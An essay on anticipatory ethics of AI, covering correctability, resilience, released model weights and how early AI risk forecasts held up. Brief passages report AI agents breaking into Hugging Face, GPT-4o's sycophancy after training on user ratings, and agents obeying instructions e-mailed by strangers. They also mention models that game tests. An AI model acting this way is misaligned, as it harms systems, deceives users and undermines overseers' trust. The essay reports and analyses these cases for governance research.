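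Early design choices can limit what a company is able to correct later. Suppose a chatbot stores the fact that a user has diabetes but doesn't record which conversation it came from. The company may later decide that deleting a conversation should also delete the memories drawn from it, but it can't do that for the old entries. Recording the source would have taken almost no effort if someone had thought of it at the time.

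Yet the designer in this example only had to guess that users would sometimes want to take things back, which is a familiar wish. Some measures also protect against harms that nobody has anticipated. A company is better prepared for most surprises if it starts with a few thousand users, keeps the previous version working and can switch a feature off completely.

De Jong's other objection is that flexibility is often reduced to periodic evaluation, where people review the technology on schedule but don't really adapt it. This objection seems to me the more serious one, because it concerns what organisations do, and no design can make a company act on bad news about a profitable product.

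In the worked example, a company detects harm 80% of the time but acts on only 30% of what it detects, so *s* is 0.24. Flexibility is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 23%.

A company can address this by deciding before launch what would make it stop and who has the authority to make that decision. Van de Poel's conditions also require a clear division of responsibilities, and both the ability and the willingness to stop. But criteria set in advance cover only harms that someone has thought of. For other harms, a person who doesn't depend on the product's success needs the power to suspend it.

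De Jong adds that some risks call for precaution. A large quantum computer could break today's encryption by working exactly as its builders intended, so making the computer adaptable would not help. People can replace the encryption instead, which is also a kind of correction. But an eavesdropper who copies encrypted messages now may be able to read them later, and no update will make those messages secret again, so people had to anticipate the problem before sending them.

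### Resilience

People who can't correct a technology may still be able to change what surrounds it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely heavily on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Unlike correctability, resilience is a property of the society that uses a technology.

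Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI risk has neither a useful set of similar cases nor a precise model. They also expect experts to keep disagreeing. So they want policymakers to prefer measures that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Examples are early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who want to use AI to defend their products.

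They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. If many applications rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. They would rather promote competition and make AI widely available, including by releasing models openly.

However, they concede that this last group of measures, the most disputed part of their programme, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That position is reasonable, but unlike most of their programme, it depends on a forecast that such an AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

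The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), questions whether spreading AI widely would help governments respond quickly. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would prefer a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

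The comparison holds for speed, since central control makes correction fast when the people at the centre see the problem and want to fix it. But if they cause the problem or choose the wrong fix, their mistake affects everyone at once. Whether concentrating control helps therefore depends on which failure we expect.

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on transparency, independent audits and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give current systems autonomous control over critical infrastructure. Most of these measures help people notice mistakes and keep them correctable, so people with very different forecasts can support them. The AI 2027 side still expects methods of control to fail as AI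 becomes increasingly superhuman, unless developers have solved alignment. In the terms of the worked example, it expects *s* to fall as the possible harm grows.

The argument resumed in May 2026 after Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan report his view that AI brings risks unknown even to its developers, and that these justify extraordinary government action. They answer that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, especially when resilience could address the same risk. They add that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they think adversaries can match the leading models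 within months.

They concede that good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also say that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That is a serious problem for their position, because defences can't limit damage if nobody has built them. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing transformative AI, argues that the necessary institutions will take years to build, so society can't wait until the technology exists to start. Correcting mistakes later therefore depends on early preparation.

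### Released model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once a company publishes them, other people make copies, and the company can't get the copies back. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can change or withdraw the model for everyone, unless someone has already stolen them.

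Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies directly to publishing a model's weights. A company that withholds the weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't take them back after publishing them. If it expects to learn something important in the meantime, it has a reason to wait even if it doesn't think the release will probably be harmful. That reason can be strong for a very capable model, but the possible harm from a small model that sorts e-mail may be so slight that a permanent release is fine.

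Publishing a model's weights makes some corrections easier. Outside researchers can study the model closely, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as an argument for open models. Users can repair a fault that the developer has ignored, or keep a version they rely on when the developer would have replaced it with a worse one. But people can also remove the model's safeguards. Publishing the weights moves the power to correct the model from one company to everyone, including people who want to make it more dangerous.

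Withholding the weights may also achieve less than it seems to. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding them only delays access by six months. That delay is still useful if defenders spend it fixing their software. But if every developer reasons that someone else would publish soon anyway, each release looks harmless, even though together the releases may make a dangerous capability permanently available to everyone.

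Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course works less well for open-model releases than for their other measures. A legislature can repeal a rule about reporting incidents, but if it decides that open releases were a mistake, it can only stop further releases and can't undo earlier ones. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists the release of an open-weight model among the sudden shocks that a resilient society must be able to absorb. So their case for open models has to rest on the strength of society's other defences.

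A cautious developer can still delay publishing a model's weights, a step it can't reverse. It can first offer the model on its own servers and pay outside testers to strip out the safeguards and see what the model will do, since ordinary customers' use won't reveal that. If the testers find nothing serious, it can then publish the weights. By then it has a finished model to study and some experience of how people use it. But it still has to judge in advance what strangers might do with the model over many years, which is the sort of judgement Collingridge hoped to make less important.

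## How well early assessments of AI have held up

We can partly test how much anyone can foresee, because people have been forecasting AI's effects for long enough to check some of the results. A forecast can be only partly right. Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) gives the example of third-party cookies, small markers that record what people do on websites. Engineers meant them to make online shopping easier, but data harvesters soon used them to track people across the web.

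A forecaster could have predicted the kind of harm cookies would cause (loss of privacy), the mechanism (companies linking visits to different sites), the timing (within five years), and the size (most people online affected). A designer trying to prevent a harm mainly needs to know its kind and mechanism, while a regulator deciding what to deal with first also needs to know its timing and size.

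### Nordmann's examples in 2026

Two of the futures that Nordmann called incredible in 2007 look about as remote now as they did then, which supports his critique. Nobody has come close to stopping ageing, and the longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Nor has anyone built a machine that makes ordinary objects molecule by molecule. Promoters of molecular manufacturing expected it within 20 to 50 years, which means 2027 at the earliest, but any work an ethicist did in 2007 to prepare the economy for abundance has so far been of no use.

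According to workshop minutes that Nordmann quoted, brain interfaces might let paralysed patients communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, but this did not happen. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with implanted electrodes, and a team in San Francisco reached 78, while ordinary conversation runs at about 160. With a large vocabulary, both systems got roughly one word in four wrong. Nordmann was therefore right about the timing, though progress was much faster than a straight-line projection from his two data points.

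He was less right about the kind of harm, since he had dismissed the worry about mental privacy. In 2025, 18 years later, another Stanford team decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The work involved only a handful of patients, but the researchers worried that a device might pick up words its user meant to keep private, so they tested a password that the user had to think of before decoding began.

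Nordmann also made a forecast himself, writing in a footnote that invasive enhancement looked "doomed from the start" economically because data gloves and similar devices would improve long before anyone wanted a brain implant. The forecast has held up for healthy people, who still don't buy implants.

Futurologists proposed rewriting criminal codes for machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. A person who did this could expect to be prosecuted. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

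The futurologists were right that somebody would have to answer for what machines do, but wrong about who. The state pursued the company under laws that apply to companies. Drafting a criminal code for machines in 2007 would have been wasted effort, whereas work on what developers owe the victims of an autonomous system would have been very useful by now.

Human-level AI, which Bostrom wanted people to consider possible by 2050, is the clearest case against Nordmann. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI is still worse than people at plenty of ordinary work,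 but Bostrom's date is 24 years away. Anthropic reported in the same month that its best public model matched human professionals on 41% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index.

Even here the critics have a point. Few people in 2007 expected such systems to come from training on enormous amounts of human writing, and much of the early work on the ethics of advanced AI described something quite different. That work was right about the kind of development but mostly wrong about how it would happen.

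Nordmann was therefore right about most of his examples but wrong about the one that has mattered most. His list shows that a set of incredible futures can contain an important one, and that nobody could have identified it just by asking which sounded least strange. It doesn't show how well ethicists forecast in general, because he picked the examples for looking incredible.

### Forecasts about AI in use

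Forecasts about AI that people already use, or soon will, are a fairer test. Lazar discusses several in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He thinks discriminatory algorithms have so far done less harm than a reader of the early literature might have feared, and he credits the researchers who warned of that harm.

Early warnings about AI described the mechanisms of harm well. In 2016 the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained that a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, for instance when its designers choose a bad stand-in for what they want to predict. Three years later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs instead of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients, so they had to be sicker than white patients to get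 the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from about 18% to 47%.

There is also some evidence that warnings reduced the harm. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs, and found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. That comparison supports Lazar, although auditing products already on sale is much easier than forecasting.

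But Lazar does not measure the total harm, and nobody else seems to have done so. In May 2025 an American court allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, to proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Workday said its customers had used the software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. If even a small fraction of those decisions were biased, the harm was large, and most of the people affected would never have known.

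Warnings about filter bubbles have held up less well. Cass Sunstein in 2001 and Eli Pariser in 2011 warned that personalised media would enclose people among those who agreed with them. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested part of this on Facebook during the 2020 American election. Only about half of what the median user saw came from like-minded sources. The researchers cut that material by about a third for some 23,000 users for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

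Algorithms can apparently still make people dislike their political opponents, but by showing them hostile material rather than by hiding the other side. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days. Showing people less or more material that was hostile to the other party changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

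Around 2019, before deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) were in wide use, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Deborah Johnson built scenarios for their use in elections. They varied who might make a deepfake, why, through which channel and at what stage of a campaign. Their scheme fits well with what happened in January 2024, when a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

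Lazar recalls that some people expected AI fakes to destroy democratic institutions on their own. This did not happen in 2024. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in that finding, but independent work is consistent with it. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

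Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, use the deepfake scenarios to separate three ways a forecast can fail:

- **Epistemic uncertainty:** the forecaster lacks a fact that somebody could find out, such as how fast false stories spread.
- **Ontological uncertainty:** she has left something important out of her picture altogether, such as social media.
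- **Aleatory uncertainty:** the outcome depends on chance, such as whether one particular video goes viral, and no research will help.

The error about the 2024 elections looks mostly epistemic. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had already reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was about zero. That finding gave forecasters reason to doubt that large numbers of fake videos could decide an election. Those who worried about fake videos may also have made an ontological error by overlooking conversation with chatbots as a means of persuasion. In experiments published in late 2025, people who discussed an election with a chatbot shifted their preferences by several points, which is more than advertisements usually achieve.

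When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released the model in stages, finishing that November, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People now use far better models for all the abuses OpenAI feared. In 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89% in a year.

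| Forecast | Kind | Mechanism | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Right | Right | Right | Unknown |
| Filter bubbles | Partly right | Mostly wrong | No clear date | Too high |
| AI fakes in the 2024 elections | Right | Right | Right | Far too high in the worst forecasts |
| Misuse of GPT-2 | Right | Right | Several years too early | Too high for GPT-2 itself |

These early assessments were least accurate about the size of the consequences. If this is generally true, early assessments are more useful to designers than to people who set priorities. But four famous cases can't establish a pattern, and a better sample would include forgotten forecasts.

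### What AI researchers foresaw about their own work

One sample of early assessments comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. The organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later, but about 1,900 of these forecasts remain, most of them by people who are not known for predicting the future.

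Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements. The average length was 169 words. About 10% of authors in effect declined to write a statement, and in theoretical work a quarter did. "Positive" and its synonyms appeared 4.6 times per statement, and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times. This measure is crude, but it suggests that authors preferred to discuss benefits. In a separate survey, most authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statement.

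*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) records the subjects raised in a random sample of 300 statements.

| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Work and jobs | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

It would be unfair to conclude that the researchers missed jobs and synthetic media, now among the most disputed effects of AI, because a paper about a faster optimisation method has no particular reason to discuss fake news. Only 10% of the statements included anything about timing, and those rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate effects from long-term ones. Most authors wrote that something could happen, which is almost impossible to refute.

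The longest and most careful statement in the sample, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and it identified several real harms, including phishing and fraudulent student essays, more than two years before ChatGPT made such essays a problem for schools. It did not cover the harm to users who come to treat a chatbot as a friend, which later led to lawsuits.

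Neither analysis tested whether the statements came true. Later work suggests that researchers haven't become much better at writing them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers in that field rarely write such statements and often fail to engage with the ethics when they do. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (Pang, 2024) reports that computer scientists usually think about harms in hindsight, for instance when a conference requires a statement.

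Stanford University tried moving the assessment to the start of a project. American ethics boards for human-subjects research are told not to consider the long-range effects of applying what the research discovers, so they do not review most AI research. Under Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, applicants for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will address them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the university releases the money only when the process is complete.

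*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the panel's first year, in which it reviewed 41 proposals. For 26 of the 35 smaller ones, the panel raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants most often wrote about whether their data represented everyone, while panellists most often added harms to particular groups. One team wanted to build a tutoring system that would keep students engaged for as long as possible. The panel pointed out that the system might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect the poorer ones who tend to drop out.

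This is decent evidence that a project's own researchers overlook risks that outsiders can see before the work begins, but it doesn't show that the risks were real, because nobody has reported what happened later. The review's effect on the research is also uncertain. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, but a third of the projects didn't reply, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change. One interviewee said the panel's concerns might have changed the project, but the data had already been collected.

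Conference reviewers assess research at a later stage still. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that reviewers at another leading conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns. Of these, 446 were rejected or withdrawn and later published or submitted elsewhere. The authors changed nothing relevant to the concern in 217 of them, mainly changed how they wrote about it in 153, and changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76 (17%). Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. The study can't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so the true effect of flagging may be somewhat larger.

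### Imagined risks and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closest to a direct test of early assessments. It compares the risks AI developers and researchers describe with harms recorded in news reports. Bias made up over 44% of the risks developers described, while discrimination and toxicity made up 27% of recorded harms. Risks tied to AI's capabilities and safety made up 37% of the risks developers described and 24% of recorded harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms received 18% of researchers' attention but made up only 4% of recorded harms.

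Comparing the shares of forecasts and harms in each category suggests that developers worry about roughly the right things and researchers worry too much about society at large, but these shares can match even if every forecast is false. For example, if developers predict that hiring software will discriminate, and a translation program insults people instead, the forecast and the harm count towards the same category.

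The record of AI incidents is also skewed toward sudden events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes one widely used repository's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public. That definition can include a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice, but it excludes gradual harms, such as a profession losing its entry-level jobs or a generation getting worse at writing. Researchers may therefore have given socioeconomic harms the right amount of attention, even if the incident record makes them look wrong.

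The *Catalog* generously calls the researchers' focus forward-looking. That may be correct, but if we excuse every unconfirmed forecast this way, no forecast can ever fail. To find out whether the researchers were right, we would need to measure slow harms by other means, such as employment statistics or repeated tests of skill.

Counting AI incidents over time doesn't help much either, because a rise could reflect more use of AI, more harm per use, or more journalists looking. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These are probably underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons not to report harm. Some databases also include harms that haven't happened. The AI Incident Database, for example, counts near misses as incidents and lists harms that have yet to occur separately as "issues", according to *Lessons for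 Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Those issues can't be used to test forecasts, because they are predictions themselves.

### Why a good warning can look wrong

Suppose ethicists correctly estimate that each of 100 products has a 60% chance of causing serious harm if nobody changes it. The developers fix 50 of them, which lowers the chance for each of those to 12%. We should expect 30 harmful products among the 50 that nobody fixed and 6 among the rest, or 36 in all. A critic who compares 36 with the predicted 60 will wrongly conclude that the ethicists exaggerated.

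In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue that we should judge anticipation by whether a team involved the right people, documented its reasoning and acted on what it found, rather than by its accuracy. If an AI tool caused harm, they would have regulators hold its developers liable for skipping those steps.

Judging developers by the procedure they followed is sensible for liability, because they can control their procedure but not the future. It is too weak as a general standard, because a team can consult everyone, document everything and still produce worthless forecasts. Unless someone compares forecasts with outcomes, nobody will find out which methods work.

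The better remedy is to treat a warning as a claim about what will happen if people do nothing, and to look for cases where they did nothing. In the example, 30 of the 50 unfixed products cause harm, which is the 60% that the ethicists predicted. (The comparison has to allow for which products developers choose to fix. If they fix the most dangerous ones first, the others will be safer than average, and the ethicists will again seem to have exaggerated.)

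OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Little of that misuse followed when it later published the model, so the warning was premature, and the precaution was not what had prevented the harm. If authors left the disputed methods unchanged in 83% of the resubmissions that Nishi and colleagues traced, most ethics flags of this kind have also had little chance to prevent the harms they predicted.

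Selective memory also makes early assessments hard to judge. People remember forecasts that came true spectacularly or failed embarrassingly, and they cite whichever ones suit their argument. With enough old books to search, someone can also find a prediction of nearly any harm. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described how readily people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the passage now reads like a forecast of AI companions. It is weaker evidence of foresight if hundreds of equally serious warnings from the same decade never came true, and nobody has counted the failures.

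Judging early assessments of AI requires checking both how many warnings came true and how many harms people had warned of. Suppose 200 warnings correctly predicted 40 serious harms, and 100 serious harms occurred in all. If each correct warning was about a different harm, 20% of the warnings came true, and people had warned of 40% of the harms. Warning about everything would raise the second figure but lower the first. Most retrospective accounts of AI ethics start from a few famous warnings, so neither figure can be calculated from them. They also overlook the opposite mistake of expecting too little, although Stanford HAI summarizes the latest report of its AI100 study, from November 2026, as finding that the technology has exceeded expectations.

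### A record that would settle the matter

Testing how well people can foresee AI's harms would require collecting forecasts before anyone knew the results, and including every forecast from a given source, not just the memorable ones. Each forecast would need to include the kind of harm, the mechanism, a date, a rough size, a probability and the precautions assumed. People who hadn't seen the forecasts would record the harms, including slow ones that never make the news. Someone would also have to note which warnings developers acted on.

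Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored fairly. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a harm an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Bold forecasts therefore score better than 50% forecasts only if they are usually correct.

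Some of the material needed to check early assessments of AI already exists. The NeurIPS statements are public and six years old. When Waeiss, Huang and colleagues published *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), Stanford had run its review for five years, so the university should have records of the risks that applicants listed, and those the panel added, for projects that finished long ago. Few of these documents contain dates or probabilities, but researchers could still check whether the predicted kinds of harm occurred through the predicted mechanisms, and compare the risks applicants foresaw with those the panel foresaw.

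Testing the forecasts would also require a baseline, such as the assumption that each new system will cause the same harms as the last, in proportion to how many people use it. Nordmann already accepts that people can anticipate familiar harms, so to refute him, ethicists would have to outperform this baseline on harms that were new when they described them.

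## Whether AI design has an early stage

Anyone who scores early forecasts must first decide which ones were early. This is fairly easy for a dam or a medicine, because engineers or chemists work on it for years before many other people encounter it. Nordmann's criticism of speculative ethics and de Jong's scale of ethics readiness both assume a period like this, when a technology is immature and its effects lie ahead. Some AI design has such a period, but much of it does not.

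### Readiness belongs to a system in a use

European Commission researchers have tried to place AI on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale. In *AI Watch*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) concluded that rating a technology such as machine translation "TRL 7" is meaningless without specifying how general the translator has to be. They rated virtual assistants at three degrees of generality.

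| What the assistant does | Level in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Answers set written questions in one domain, such as ticket sales | 9 |
| Answers spoken questions across many domains | 7–9 |
| Handles any request, models its user, learns routines and anticipates needs | 1–3 |

The last row soon began to look out of date. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could discuss almost anything, and by February 2024 OpenAI was testing a memory, a simple way of modelling the user. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had noted that some large technology companies go from a low level to a working product in less than a year.

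The level also depends on what people let a system do. The same general-purpose model can answer questions in a chat window or work unsupervised for hours with access to its user's e-mail and bank account. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, has proposed rating such agents one task at a time. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) describe a ladder on which an agent must first show that it can do the task. Higher rungs require it to stay within the task, keep secrets, leave its user in control and resist attack. They argue that nobody can make claims about an agent's reliability without a list of the tasks it supports.

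An assessment in December 2025 found that no agent for airline booking, shop orders or phone support did well enough in research tests to justify a full test of whether it could do the job. It used a demanding measure, how often an agent passed four runs in a row. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes four in a row only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then. But that month, the same kind of general-purpose model that hundreds of millions of people were already using for chat was still experimental for airline booking.

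Other frameworks also assess the setting in which a system is used. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) assesses one system in one deployment, because a hospital can be ready for AI in general and still lack the trained operators or referral pathways that a particular model needs. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), written with military users in mind, adds a check on whether operators know the system's limits. On these views, software can return to an early stage when it is installed in a second hospital.

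### Where the scales break down

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), by Alexander Lavin and colleagues, gives a system the level of its least mature part. If a chatbot at level 9 gains a payment module at level 3, the whole system is at level 3. This usefully guards against rating a product by its most impressive part. But every part can be mature while the combination is new. Language models, e-mail accounts and web browsers were all established products before anyone connected them, so the rule would put an agent built from them at level 9. A stranger can e-mail instructions to such an agent, and the agent may follow them. The rule misses this hazard because none of the parts had it alone.

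Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, close this gap by not letting a ready-made component pass its level on to new work. They combine three earlier scales, including the two just described, into one formula:

level = min(*e*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *r*)

Here *e* is the level that the project's tests support. Each *c* is a cap for one possible weakness, such as unclear rights to the data, and equals 9 if nobody has reported the weakness, or 6 or 4 if somebody has. *r* is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise. For example, a thesis on detecting tomatoes earned a 5 for its experiments, but the formula gave it a 4 because its author reported that the real test images were badly balanced between classes.

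They also had a language model rate ten graduate theses on several scales. The average rating was 4.7 on the original TRL scale and 6.2 on the Commission researchers' version for AI. One thesis reached level 7 on the AI scale, which is meant for prototypes in real operation, because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. No human experts rated the theses, so the correct ratings are unknown. The difference between the scales still matters for de Jong's scheme, in which ethicists focus mainly on consequences once a technology reaches level 7. Six of the ten theses reach that level on the AI scale, and none do on the original.

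Finished products are no easier to rate. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) give released agents 0 to 7 stripes for how well their makers have built in safeguards, such as a limit on how long the agent can run. They examined 30 public projects using only code and documentation, and a project can earn at most two stripes on that evidence. Seventeen projects got one stripe and one got two. The language models used as judges could not settle the other 12 because their evidence lacked the necessary files. When the judges were given the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the selection of evidence.

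A project's readiness level can also fall. Lavin and colleagues' method lets a project go back a stage when its developers rework it. Vasquez and colleagues cite research in which commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, drop to level 1 on a scale that accounts for AI-specific risks. Both are hard to reconcile with a one-way stream from research to use.

De Jong could adapt her proposal to account for this. She already rates quantum sensing separately from quantum computing, and she could rate a chatbot separately from an agent built on the same model. But she would have to give up the idea that a technology emerges only once. A company that has sold a chatbot for three years and now lets it make payments is running a new experiment, however familiar the chatbot is.

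### What developers can foresee when they choose

The period when a company trains a general-purpose model does resemble the early stage in the critics' argument. Most of the model's eventual uses are unknown, but the company is already making choices that will affect all of them. It makes other choices, such as how much to let the model remember and do, before it has seen many people use the resulting system.

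| Choice | What the developer can measure at the time | What it can only imagine | What becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which languages and sources the data cover; whether the model repeats private passages | What people will use the model for; how it will affect writers' incomes | What the model has learned from a document, since reliable removal usually means retraining |
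| Training reward | Whether the model flatters, bluffs or games its tests | How years of its advice will change what people believe | Users' attachment to the model's manner |
| Memory | What the system stores in test conversations; whether deletion works | What people will confide; who will demand the records | Disclosures that have already reached someone else |
| Autonomy | How often an agent finishes a task or exceeds its instructions | How firms will reorganise around agents | Payments and messages already sent; routines that depend on the agent |
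| Release of weights | What the model does once testers have removed its safeguards | What strangers will build with it | The release itself |

Most entries in the second column concern how the system behaves, and most in the third concern how people will respond to it. Developers can run the system as often as they like before release to see how it behaves, but they have no equivalent way to see how society will respond. So Nordmann's objection has little force against the second column and a good deal against the third.

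A developer can also fail to measure something it could have measured. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a training reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its release checks had included no test for flattery, and that some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. An ethicist could have recommended such a test without knowing the future, because anyone who rewards an adviser for pleasing people should expect some flattery.

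That August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. This was technically simple because the weights were on OpenAI's own servers, but users had become fond of the model, and so many objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI chose the reward used in training, it could have tested whether the model flattered users, but it would have had to guess whether they would grow fond of it.

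Developers can test directly for some harms that come from training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, some containing people's names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. A company can run the same kind of test before release and remove the offending documents before the next training run. It can't test this way for a use that nobody has thought of.

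Tests of autonomy also have a statistical limit. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, that upper bound is about 0.3%. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it could still make up to about 3,000 serious mistakes daily. This estimate assumes that the customers' tasks resemble the tests.

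### Chatbot memory from idea to release

The boundary between the second and third columns moves during development. Suppose a company is adding memory to its chatbot and sorts its questions by when it could answer them.

| Stage | Questions it can answer | Questions that are still premature |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Why should a chatbot remember people? Would it store facts about people who never use it, such as a user's sister? Should it ask first? | How much of what it stores will be intimate? |
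| Prototype, tested on invented conversations | Does deleting a conversation delete the memories drawn from it? Does the system store a diagnosis after a user has told it not to? Can a web page plant a false memory? | What will real people tell it? Will they ever open the settings? |
| Staff use | How many entries do employees find wrong or unwelcome? Do old memories spoil new answers? | How will teenagers use it, or couples who share a laptop? |
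| Release to a few thousand users | What share of the entries is intimate? How many users know that the memory is on? | How often will rare harms occur? Will courts or insurers ask for the records? |
| General release | Which rare harms have occurred, and to whom? | What does it do to people to have a machine remember them for ten years? |

The first row already includes design questions that matter ethically, such as whether to store facts about a user's sister. The company doesn't need to predict the consequences to know that she hasn't agreed to it.

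A question that it is too early to answer can still affect what the company builds. At the prototype stage, the company can't know whether users will open the settings, but it can add a counter to find out later. It can also choose the default that does less harm if they don't. In the worst case, the company doesn't ask the question or record any data, and after a year of general release it has no more evidence than it had at the start.

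The staff use row is the most likely to mislead, because employees of an AI company are mostly adults with technical jobs, and they may hesitate to tell their employer's chatbot about a divorce. If they report few intimate memories, the same may not be true of other users.

### When the gap closes

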